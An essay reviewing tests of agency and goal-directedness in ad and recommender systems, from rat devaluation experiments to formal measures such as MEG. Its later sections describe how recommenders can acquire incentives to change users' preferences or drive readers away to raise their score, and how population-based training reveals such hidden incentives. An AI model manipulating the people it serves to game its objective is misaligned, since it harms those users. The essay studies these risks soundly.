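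Engineers keep retraining most ad systems on records that the systems helped to produce, so these systems are neither frozen nor copied. Today's ads may also change what visitors like. Butlin's discussion of AlexNet implies that this isn't enough to give a system a goal. He writes that even if AlexNet's outputs had affected its later inputs, it could not have learned to exploit the effect, because its training compared each output only with the correct answer for that input. The same is true of a predictor that retrains on clicks every hour.

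The selection loop is harder to judge. Suppose engineers test a new model on half the users for a month and count purchases. If its early ads make people more likely to buy in later weeks, purchases rise and the engineers keep the model, perhaps without knowing why it did better. This resembles Monte Carlo control, a form of reinforcement learning that Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency. A system that uses it adds up the reward that follows each action and comes to favour actions with higher average totals, without representing which situations they led to.

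But the engineers might assign each *request* at random to the old model or the new one. Both models would then serve the same changed users, and later purchases would count equally for both, so the new model would get no credit for having changed anybody. Whether the loop is sensitive to instrumental value can thus depend on how engineers run their tests. Butlin allows that a history of selection can give rise to goals, so a predictor that survived months of the first kind of test might arguably have a goal, even though its training was supervised. The argument is weak, because the loop scores a whole model on millions of choices at once, and people make the final decision.

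The answer also depends on what one counts as the system. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. One observer might consider the predictor over a few milliseconds, and another the software and its engineers over a year. They could give different answers and both be right, because they would be describing different things.

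Passing Butlin's test establishes only a minimal kind of agency. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be described as acting for reasons. *Two kinds of purposive action* similarly distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that somebody does for reasons. The Q-learner's actions in the visitor example are of the first kind. It shows the florist's ad because that ad has the higher number, and the number is higher because visitors come back, but the learner doesn't represent their return when it chooses.

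*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. Before each choice, an ad system's serving loop estimates what would happen if it showed each candidate ad, including those it won't show. It looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't search through sequences of actions as Butlin's example does. But within that step it evaluates alternatives more explicitly than the Q-learner does, even though the Q-learner has the better claim to be an agent by Butlin's test.

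### What happens when the outcome loses its value?

Psychologists use a method called outcome devaluation to test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. They train the animal to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless to it, and see whether it stops. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that had nothing to do with the lever. They then gave some rats an aversion to the first food and the others an aversion to the second. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the lever food was sucrose pellets and that the researchers paired eating them with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

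In the test, the rats could press the lever but no food arrived. Rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others. They could not have learned during the test that pressing now brought something nasty, because the lever delivered nothing. Illness alone can't explain the difference either, since the other rats had an equally strong aversion to the other food. The rats seem to have combined two pieces of knowledge, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. An animal pressing out of habit would have carried on, as rats often do after long training.

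Failing the test doesn't always indicate a habit. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. After one bout of illness, the rats cut back on whichever action came last but performed the first as often as before. In a second experiment, rats cut back on the first action too if they had tasted the solution again before the test. Apparently the new value didn't reach the process that controlled the first action until the rats tasted the solution again. Anyone who tries this test on a machine has to check that the change of value has reached the part that chooses.

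*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to run the test on an AI agent. The experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without mentioning it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

In an ad auction, the advertiser can tell the system that an outcome has lost its value. Suppose ad B is winning with a bid of $0.50 per click and a click rate of 5 per cent. The advertiser then sells out of the product, no longer wants clicks, and changes the bid to zero. B's value per showing falls from $0.025 to zero, and ad A wins the next request, although nobody has retrained the system and B's estimated click rate is still 5 per cent. The auction passes the test because it keeps the chance of an outcome separate from its value.

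Engineers could instead train a serving system end to end, so that a single network takes in the facts about a visitor and picks an ad, with clicks as its reward. Such a network doesn't store the value of a click separately. When B's shop sells out, the network keeps showing B, and it will do so indefinitely if it has stopped learning. If it is still learning, engineers can record B's clicks as worth zero, but the network takes time to adjust. A simple learner that scores B at 0.05 and A at 0.01, and moves an ad's score by a hundredth of the error after each showing, would need about 160 more showings of B before it preferred A. If B's score were instead the average over all its showings, with 10,000 so far, the learner would need 40,000 more.

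Butlin's test and the devaluation test can therefore give opposite results. An auction that multiplies bids by estimates responds at once to devaluation but isn't an agent on Butlin's account, because it doesn't take later visits into account. A recommender trained over a long horizon without a model of its environment is an agent on his account but can behave habitually. Butlin warns that his notion of a goal isn't meant to capture the psychologists' contrast between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends such learners by arguing that habits can be intentional too. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear on purpose but without thinking. However, an intention to get somewhere guides the driver's habits, and one would have to show that something comparable guides the recommender.

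The predictor fails the devaluation test. When clicks lose their value, its estimates stay the same, as they should, because a click's value doesn't affect how likely the click is. If somebody made accuracy worthless by switching off the predictor's training, it would still keep producing estimates. The selection loop passes easily, but only because its engineers respond to the change. They can start judging models by something else the same day they hear that clicks no longer matter.

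The auction's success is less impressive than the rats' because a spreadsheet that multiplied two columns would also pass the test. The auction also passes only for outcomes that have a value in its formula. If the company decided that purchases people later regret are worthless, the auction would keep favoring ads that lead to them until somebody rewrote the formula. An advertiser also can't devalue the highest expected payment itself, because the formula ranks ads by expected payment. The test shows that the auction treats clicks as a means, but it can't show whether the auction has anything that should be called a final goal.

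Nobody can simply read the formula in a trained network. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* notes that devaluation tasks are simple enough for a system to solve in many ways, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence of how it chooses. Researchers also have to alter the system's internal workings and see what changes.

### Agents in some respects

Butlin himself gave the verdicts on supervised learners and bandits. The other verdicts below come from applying the tests to systems that the tests' inventors did not discuss.

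| Test | Predictor | Serving loop | Selection loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback corrects it (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Yes | Yes for budgets, only loosely for choosing ads | Only if it has a definite target |
| A goal predicts it well (Dennett) | Partly | Yes | Yes, but the goal may be the staff's |
| Learning put an indicator in charge (Dretske) | Yes | Yes for choosing ads, no for budgets | No, apart from what the staff learn |
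| Learning is sensitive to later effects (Butlin) | No | No for a bandit, yes if trained over a long horizon | Arguably, if tests follow the same users over time |
| It changes when the outcome loses value (Adams and Dickinson) | No | Yes if it multiplies estimates by bids, no if trained end to end on clicks | Yes, because the staff respond |

One response to such a mixed result is to rate systems on several dimensions instead of looking for a single answer. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* describes these systems as "neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents" and rates them on eight dimensions of agency. His example is a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise watch time. It scores highly on goal-directedness and on structural coherence, meaning that its parts work together, and fairly well on learning and flexibility.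 It scores low to moderate on autonomy, since it acts only when a user turns up, and on coordinating its actions over time. It scores very poorly on embodiment and on reflecting on its own goals.

Crook calls his ratings rough, and the high score for goal-directedness needs better support. He reasons that all of the system's actions serve a specific objective because training maximised it, but a trained system can depart from its training objective, as the agent that ignored the moved coin did. An ad system that handles each request separately would also score lower than his recommender on coordination over time.

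The profile is most useful for explaining why such systems might catch people off guard. According to Crook, people recognise agents largely by their bodies, their self-started movement and their persistence over time, and a recommender has little of any of these. An agent is harder to deal with when it learns fast, behaves flexibly and pursues its goals effectively, but none of these traits is visible on a screen. Someone who would be wary of a salesman may therefore scroll through a feed without caution, even when the feed works against what she wants from her evening.

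In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018), Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman call a program an intelligent software agent if it can be described as having a model of its environment, using the model to act towards its goals, and gathering information that improves the model. Google's ad software is one of their examples. It combines what each click would pay with the chance of a click, and they idealise this as calculating an expected utility, the quantity that Good's rational chooser maximises. They take no position on whether such programs are moral agents.

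Their definition depends on what "one can describe", so it is close to Dennett's test and has the same weakness. Burr and colleagues accept that a program may not work out the result of every possible action, because simple rules of thumb can produce effective behaviour. We therefore learn little about how a program works inside by calling it an agent. The definition does make clear that the program's goal may differ from its user's. Engineers often treat "show people what is relevant to them" and "get the most clicks" as the same goal, but people also click on misleading headlines and then find nothing they wanted. If a recommender keeps promoting such headlines, the goal of getting clicks predicts its behaviour better than the goal of showing relevant items.

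## What do formal measures of goal-directedness say about such systems?

Researchers have developed mathematical tests for questions such as whether "get clicks" predicts a recommender's behaviour better than "show relevant items", and by how much. These tests give a number or a definite yes or no. Anyone using one must specify which system, choices and outcomes they mean, and for an ad system the result depends heavily on what they specify.

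### Would different effects lead to different choices?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

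The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. If the experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, a mouse that has enough trials to learn this will start going left, so it passes the test. The change has to last for many trials because the mouse can't adapt to a single move made without warning.

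Kenton and colleagues add two checks, each of which cuts a causal link. The first tests whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If the mouse landed in a random square whatever it tried to do, moving the cheese should no longer affect which way it tries to go. The second separates final goals from instrumental ones. The mouse normally responds to changes in the ice because the ice affects where it ends up. If its position stopped affecting whether it got cheese, it would stop responding to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to getting cheese.

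In principle, this second check could show whether a system has learning as a final goal. An experimenter would cut the link between the system's knowledge and everything else it might value, then change which option provides information. If the system still adapted its choices to get the information, it would count as valuing information for its own sake. But the result depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model omits the real goal, the method will label whatever leads directly to it as the goal. A model of the ad business with clicks but not payments could therefore make clicks look like a final goal.

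### When the choice of ad stops mattering for clicks

In the earlier auction, ad B ($0.50 per click, estimated click rate 5 per cent) beat ad A ($2.00 per click, 1 per cent). Suppose a fault in the page makes 3 per cent of visitors click by accident, whichever ad they see, and stops everyone else from clicking. The choice of ad then no longer affects the number of clicks.

If engineers have frozen the predictor, its estimates don't change and B keeps winning, bringing in $0.015 per showing when A would bring in $0.06. If the predictor is still retraining, its estimate for B falls from 5 per cent towards 3. Once it drops below 4 per cent, B's estimated value per showing is less than A's $0.020, and A wins. New data then raise the estimate for A to 3 per cent as well. The system therefore adapts as the definition requires only when it includes the retraining process.

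Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that a thermostat counts as an agent only when considered together with its design process. If somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen generally isn't an agent, but its training process is. Butlin, by contrast, counts the frozen learner as an agent. Kenton and colleagues admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

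That insight is more persuasive for an ad system than for a thermostat, because the software that retrains the predictor runs all the time. Widening the boundary further makes the test too easy. If the system includes engineers who would notice the faulty page and respond, almost any software would pass, and the engineers' goals would explain why.

The boundary can also affect how many agents there are. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those estimates to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies two agents here, a critic that aims at accurate estimates and an actor that aims at whatever the critic rates highly. When the same system is modelled with fewer variables, it is a single agent that aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues warn that someone who treated only the critic as an agent would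 wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

An ad system has a similar structure, with the predictor as the critic and the auction as the actor. The system as a whole could aim at payments even though the predictor is trained only for accuracy. As the actor-critic case shows, the two parts can together steer towards an outcome that is not in the predictor's objective.

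### How well does a goal predict the choices?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) identifies several weaknesses in the method from *Discovering Agents*, an earlier paper that two of the same researchers worked on. The method requires the modeller to mark some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where the cheese usually is in a model of a mouse, but it doesn't define what makes something a mechanism. It finds an agent in the mouse model when those variables are included, but not in essentially the same model without them. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer, and the 2024 paper describes it as theoretical rather than practical.

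Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), puts a number on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if assuming the goal helps to predict it. For a system that makes one choice at a time, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility U, a score for each possible outcome.
2. Work out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence. For each level, take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system.
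3. Find the level that best predicts what the real system does.
4. Measure how much better this prediction is than assuming that the system picks at random.

The behaviour in step 2 has a simple form:

P(choice) = e^(β × U(choice)) / (sum of e^(β × U(option)) over all the options)

U(choice) is the expected utility of the choice in the current situation, and β is the level of competence. If β is 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option becomes more and more likely, and a negative β favours the worst. The score is then:

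MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln P(choice) − ln(1 / number of options)]

The average is over the choices the real system makes. For a sequence of choices, the measure sums the terms, and the utilities must include later consequences.

Suppose an ad system serves two equally common types of user, gardeners and runners, and has two ads, one for a florist and one for running shoes. The utility is 1 if the ad fits the user and 0 if it doesn't. If the system shows each type the right ad 90 per cent of the time, β = ln 9 (about 2.2) predicts its behaviour best, because it gives the right ad a probability of 0.9. The average of ln P is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Picking at random would give ln 0.5 = −0.693, so the score is about 0.37 nats.

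| Behaviour | How often the ad fits | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always shows the florist's ad | 50% | 0 |
| Right ad for each type 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
| Right ad for each type 90% of the time | 90% | 0.37 |
| Always the right ad | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always the wrong ad | 0% | 0.69 |

The last row follows from the definition, though it looks like a mistake. A system that never shows the right ad avoids it as reliably as the best system finds it, and neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest the option of making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

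The measure can also quantify how much better one candidate goal predicts a system's choices than another. Suppose that each request has two candidate ads, and that the ad with the higher expected payment is also the more clickable one on 70 per cent of requests. An auction that always picks the higher payment scores 0.69 for payments but only about 0.08 for clicks, if the difference in click rates is the same on every request. Assuming that the auction's goal is payments therefore predicts its choices much better than assuming that its goal is clicks.

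MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the units of utility, so counting a good fit as 1 or as 100 gives the same result. They also prove that the score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect, so every ad system on the faulty page scores zero for clicks. The highest possible score rises with the number of options and choices. It is 0.69 for one choice between two ads and 6.9 for one choice among a thousand, so a higher score on a bigger task doesn't necessarily mean a stronger goal. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random.

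### A lookup table gets the same score

Suppose an engineer writes a table with two lines, "gardener: florist" and "runner: shoes". The table scores 0.69, the same as a program that learned to make those choices from millions of clicks. MEG depends only on behaviour, so it can't detect learning. If the users' tastes later swapped, only the learning program would recover, and Kenton and colleagues' test can reveal this kind of difference. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour under the conditions of measurement, and suggest measuring it under altered conditions too.

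Exploration can even lower a learner's score. If the program has learned the right ad for each type but picks at random on one visit in ten, it shows the right ad 95 per cent of the time and its score falls to 0.49. The random picks may be how it detects a change in tastes, but they count as errors because each visit is scored separately. An analyst could instead score a whole campaign, treating the record of past clicks as part of each situation. Exploring for the sake of later clicks would then count as competent behaviour, but the number of situations would become enormous.

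MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on "pseudo-terminal goals" shows that the measure cannot always distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. If a system can influence an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as highly for the intermediate step as for the outcome. Suppose every click pays the same and the choice of ad affects income only through clicks. The system will then score at least as highly for clicks as for income, even if its designers programmed it to maximise only income. Distinguishing the two goals would require breaking the link between clicks and income, as in Kenton and colleagues' second check.

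The choice of variables can mislead in other ways. A system that always shows the florist's ad scores 0 for fitting the user but 0.69 for the goal "the florist's ad appears". MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if any goal is allowed. A low score can also mean that the analyst has not measured the goal the system is pursuing.

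### Experiments on a simulated cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent an extra square up with probability 0.3. The agent gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

The first experiment used agents that usually made the best move and replaced a growing share of their moves with random ones. The score for the true reward fell from 2.4 with 10 per cent random moves to 0.2 with 50 per cent, and to almost zero beyond that. A neural network also searched for the reward function that best predicted the moves. The score for that function fell too, from 26.1 to 2.9 and eventually to about 0.1.

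The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, because an agent that makes the best move at least nine times in ten would seem to be pursuing the true reward. The gap probably arises because the measure is built on the assumption that a competent agent avoids serious mistakes more reliably than minor ones. These agents were as likely to step towards the cliff at random as to make a harmless detour, so the formula fits their behaviour only if their competence is assumed to be low. An ad system that explores by picking ads at random would score lower for the same reason.

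The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four:

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation, because many different policies would succeed. As the task gets easier, the score for the true reward falls overall, though it rises slightly at the last step. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as if only those mattered. These were small simulations in which the researchers knew every rule, and they warn that the calculation may be intractable for large systems. It also requires running different policies in the real environment, which an outsider with only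 a log of a platform's ads could not do.

### Measuring without naming a goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks like the product of *some* goal, without specifying which. They imagine generating policies in three ways. One picks a policy at random. Another picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly the best for it. A third does the same with a sparse reward, which is close to zero in most situations, so that a good policy has to look further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy is then a ratio, for example:

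G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random policy)

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict where a policy came from. If both sources are equally common and the classifier gives an 80 per cent chance that a reward was involved, G is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

One experiment tested this on 10,000 random toy worlds, each with ten states and four actions. It used optimal policies for half of them and random policies for the rest. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy chose to stay in the same state, followed by how many other states it kept within reach. Policies that looked goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and kept more states within reach, which fits earlier work on why agents with many different goals would seek power.

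This measure cannot distinguish between policies in a simple ad system where the ad shown never affects which user comes next. With two types of user and two ads, as in the earlier example, there are four fixed policies. A random reward is equally likely to favour either ad for each type of user, so it makes all four policies equally likely, just as picking a policy at random does. G is therefore 1 for every policy, including the one that always shows the right ad. The ratio can differ from 1 only when actions affect later situations, a condition Butlin also requires for agency.

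Xu and Rivera then applied the idea to LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. They trained versions of it on mathematics problems, scoring either every token or only one random token in each sequence, as rough analogues of dense and sparse rewards. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could partly distinguish the two kinds of model, even when they were trained on a different set of problems. It placed models scored on ten tokens in between. This shows that the training method affects a model's internal activity, but it is only weak evidence about goals, because Xu and Rivera assumed the analogy between sparse scoring and goal-directedness and did not test it. They call their results preliminary and acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed.

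### Is there a fact to measure?

The sceptics think better methods will not remove these difficulties. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues divide agency into four properties and argue that each depends on a choice the observer makes. The observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables settle whether the system causes its own actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes count as adaptation.

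A goal can be found for anything, so it is hard to avoid choosing which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. The frozen predictor adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, since it gives different estimates for different searches. If only a change in its rule counts, it doesn't adapt, because the same search always produces the same estimate.

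Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is stronger than their argument supports. Speed is also relative to a frame, but crash investigators have good reason to measure it relative to the road. Similarly, someone predicting what an ad system will do over the next year should include its retraining, which can be left out when predicting the next second. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues do not yet define a frame mathematically or say how to choose one.

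Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MacDermott and colleagues and Xu and Rivera directly. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid without cheese. No behaviour is better than any other there, so a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse just wandering both score zero, the highest score available. The faulty page creates the same problem, since a system built to get clicks and a system indifferent to them both score zero. An analyst could not distinguish them from the original record of choices alone, but could do so by repairing the page and watching whether their choices change.

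It is harder to decide how specifically to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. An ad system's record might equally fit "get clicks", "get clicks today" and "get clicks from people on phones". Experiments can rule out some descriptions, but a more detailed one always fits the results so far.

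They also argue that the calculations break down when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on what the other will do, and the work required by a standard method for solving such problems grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In real ad auctions, advertisers likewise change their bids in response to the auction and to each other, so a score that treats their behavior as fixed could predict badly once they react.

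Looking inside the system doesn't obviously help, since different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing. This is modest evidence against finding goals inside machines, because the networks only sorted points into groups and it is doubtful that they had goals. Raw weights are also an unpromising place to look, because reordering a network's units changes its weights without changing what it does. Xu and Rivera's classifier used the activity inside a model instead, and had some success. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the kind of classifier they used may explain the failure.

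They would prefer to put systems in realistic simulations and watch how their behaviour develops, without first assuming that the systems have internal goals. But they are open to the reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful even if they don't capture an objective property, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. This reply seems right for ad systems, where the measures can be useful without agreement on whether the serving loop *really* wants anything. Another team with the same access could check the claim that, over single requests on last month's traffic, the serving loop scored 0.5 nats for clicks. The company could also repeat the measurement after each update, and a sudden rise in the score for an outcome that nobody intended would be worth investigating.

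### Testing whether a system keeps its goal

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model steering through a grid towards a target. It compares the model's moves with the best possible ones and also analyses its internal representations. Combining the two could help with a weakness of purely behavioural tests, since an agent may miss its target because it lacks skill rather than because it lacks a goal.

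*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions to test whether a system only appears to have goals or has mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". The paper treats goal-directedness as a continuum from simple dynamical systems to living things and current AI, and sets out a research programme for measuring, locating and controlling goal information.

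One could try tests of this kind on an ad system by altering something stored in it and observing the result. If an engineer changes a bid, the winning ad can change at once, so the bids store information that directs the choices. If the engineer overwrites the florist's click estimate with one that is far too high, retraining brings it back down, as it does with any overestimate, so the system stabilises its estimates. But if the engineer changes the training objective from clicks to purchases, the predictor starts learning to predict purchases. Nothing in the software restores the old objective, so only the company's staff would change it back.

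## Do adaptive systems learn to change the people they serve?

An ad program can get more clicks by guessing better what visitors like, or by changing the visitors so that they are easier to please. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that social media platforms already use algorithms that change their users. When an algorithm chooses posts to maximise clicks, he writes, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He thinks that people with extreme political views click more predictably, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of these algorithms.

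*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage and asks for the evidence. The writer accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubts that today's systems do, because making people more predictable is hard and the gain would probably be small compared with the random variation in clicks and the gain from showing people what they already like. The writer also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them about something new. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos without any change in her tastes. One answer notes that Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications, which could give a system an incentive to change its users, though a myopic method might have worked as well.

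### Side effects and exploitation

When an ad program shows more and more shoe ads and visitors click on more of them, there are three possible explanations:

- **No change.** The visitors were runners all along, and the program has found this out.
- **Side effect.** The program shows shoe ads because they already draw the most clicks, and seeing them also makes people keener on running.
- **Exploitation.** The program shows shoe ads to people who don't yet care for them, because this makes them click more later.

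Only exploitation, where the program changes people because doing so raises its score, is evidence that it has a goal that involves changing them. Changes that are only side effects can do just as much harm.

Suppose a visitor will come 100 times. She clicks on the florist's ad 4 per cent of the time and on the shoe ad 3 per cent of the time, but seeing the shoe ad 20 times would raise her click rate for it to 6 per cent. On average, showing the florist's ad every time brings 4 clicks, and showing the shoe ad every time brings 20 × 0.03 + 80 × 0.06 = 5.4. A program that exploits this loses 0.2 clicks over the first 20 visits and gains 1.6 over the other 80.

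Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, turn this idea into a test. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. In such a world, the visitor's click rate for shoes would stay at 3 per cent, and training would produce a program that shows her the florist's ad. If the real program shows her shoes, it does so because of how the ads change her. Researchers can't run this test on the public, because they can't switch off the effect of ads on people's tastes, but they can run it on simulated users.

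### When changing people can raise the score

A system can exploit its effect on users only if that effect influences its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) represents this in a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. It defines a system as having an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if controlling that variable is a way to raise the system's score. For example, a system scored on clicks might be able to choose a post only for its effect on the user's opinions, while the post's other effects stayed the same. The incentive exists if this choice would change the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy.

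They prove that, for a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the score. In their example of a system that recommends a series of posts, the chain is:

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The user's *original* opinions also affect clicks, but the system has no incentive to change them, because they were formed before it showed any posts. If the posts changed the user's later opinions but those opinions had no effect on clicks, the system would have no incentive to change them either, and any change would be a side effect.

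This is why the scoring period matters so much. When engineers score an ad program only on whether a visitor clicks the ad in front of her, her tastes next month can't affect the score, but if they count all her clicks over the month, the ad can affect the score by changing her tastes. Most published ad systems use the short period, though YouTube's recommender has also counted later rewards.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by changing the reward. A separately trained model would predict what the user would have clicked on with her original opinions, and those predicted clicks would determine the system's reward instead of real ones. Changing her opinions would then not increase the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people's interests also change for other reasons. If a user became interested in politics because of a friend, a recommender that relied on the model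 of her original opinions would keep showing her very little of it. Engineers would need to separate the changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway, and nobody yet knows how to do this well.

The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is or whether a learner will discover it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learners discover such incentives.

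### Hidden and revealed incentives

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A news site's recommender can change who visits, for instance if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or change what the same readers click on. Krueger and colleagues point out that such a shift may be welcome. For example, a device that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts.

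They use three distinctions to describe a learner's incentives. Suppose a recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts its readers, and some readers are easier to predict than others.

- The incentive to drive unpredictable readers away is *present*, because doing so would raise accuracy.
- It is *hidden* from a learner that would not learn to drive them away more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise it is *revealed*. A myopic learner that never sees how its choices affect the readership is an example of a learner from which the incentive may be hidden.
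- The learner *pursues* the incentive if it does drive readers away. It may fail to do so even when the incentive is revealed, perhaps because it can't work out which articles would have this effect or because another strategy pays better.

When a complicated recommender doesn't change its readers, it is therefore hard to tell whether the incentive to change them was hidden from the learner or the learner just wasn't good enough to act on it. Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

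### A bad guess that pays off later

In the first test, a learner guesses two random numbers each round, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero. The second always has a variance of 1. The first normally varies too, but it is exactly zero, and so easy to predict, if the learner guessed more than 0.5 for the second number in the previous round.

The expected loss from guessing g for the second number is 1 + g². The best guess for the current round is therefore zero, and a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss. But that guess removes all the variance in the first number in the next round. If that variance is 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an average loss of 2 per round, while one that always guesses just above 0.5 for the second number averages about 1.25. The guess above 0.5 represents a recommendation that does badly now but makes the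 user easier to predict.

An ordinary learner corrects each guess using the error on that same guess, which pulls the guess back towards zero. The benefit of manipulating the next round comes a round later and doesn't affect this correction. Ordinary learners therefore passed the test, meaning they almost never settled on the manipulative guess.

Krueger and colleagues then added a form of meta-learning called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side, each with its own copy of the task. At regular intervals, the procedure does three things:

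1. It measures how well each learner did in the last round of the interval.
2. It overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent.
3. It makes small random changes to the learners' settings, such as how far each error moves a guess.

A learner whose guess rises above 0.5 by chance soon faces an easier task and gets a better score, so the procedure copies it. With large populations, learners often failed the test. The loss was unchanged and each learner still corrected only its current errors, but the procedure that chose among them rewarded the results of earlier guesses.

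### A game against one's earlier self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Unusually, cooperation counts as failure here, because the agents' objective is to maximise only the current reward, and the researchers wanted to prevent them from giving up reward now to change their future situation.

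Myopic agents without meta-learning defected, as intended. Agents in population-based training often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and the intervals between copying steps were short. Large populations are more likely to contain a rare cooperator, and short intervals create more chances to copy it.

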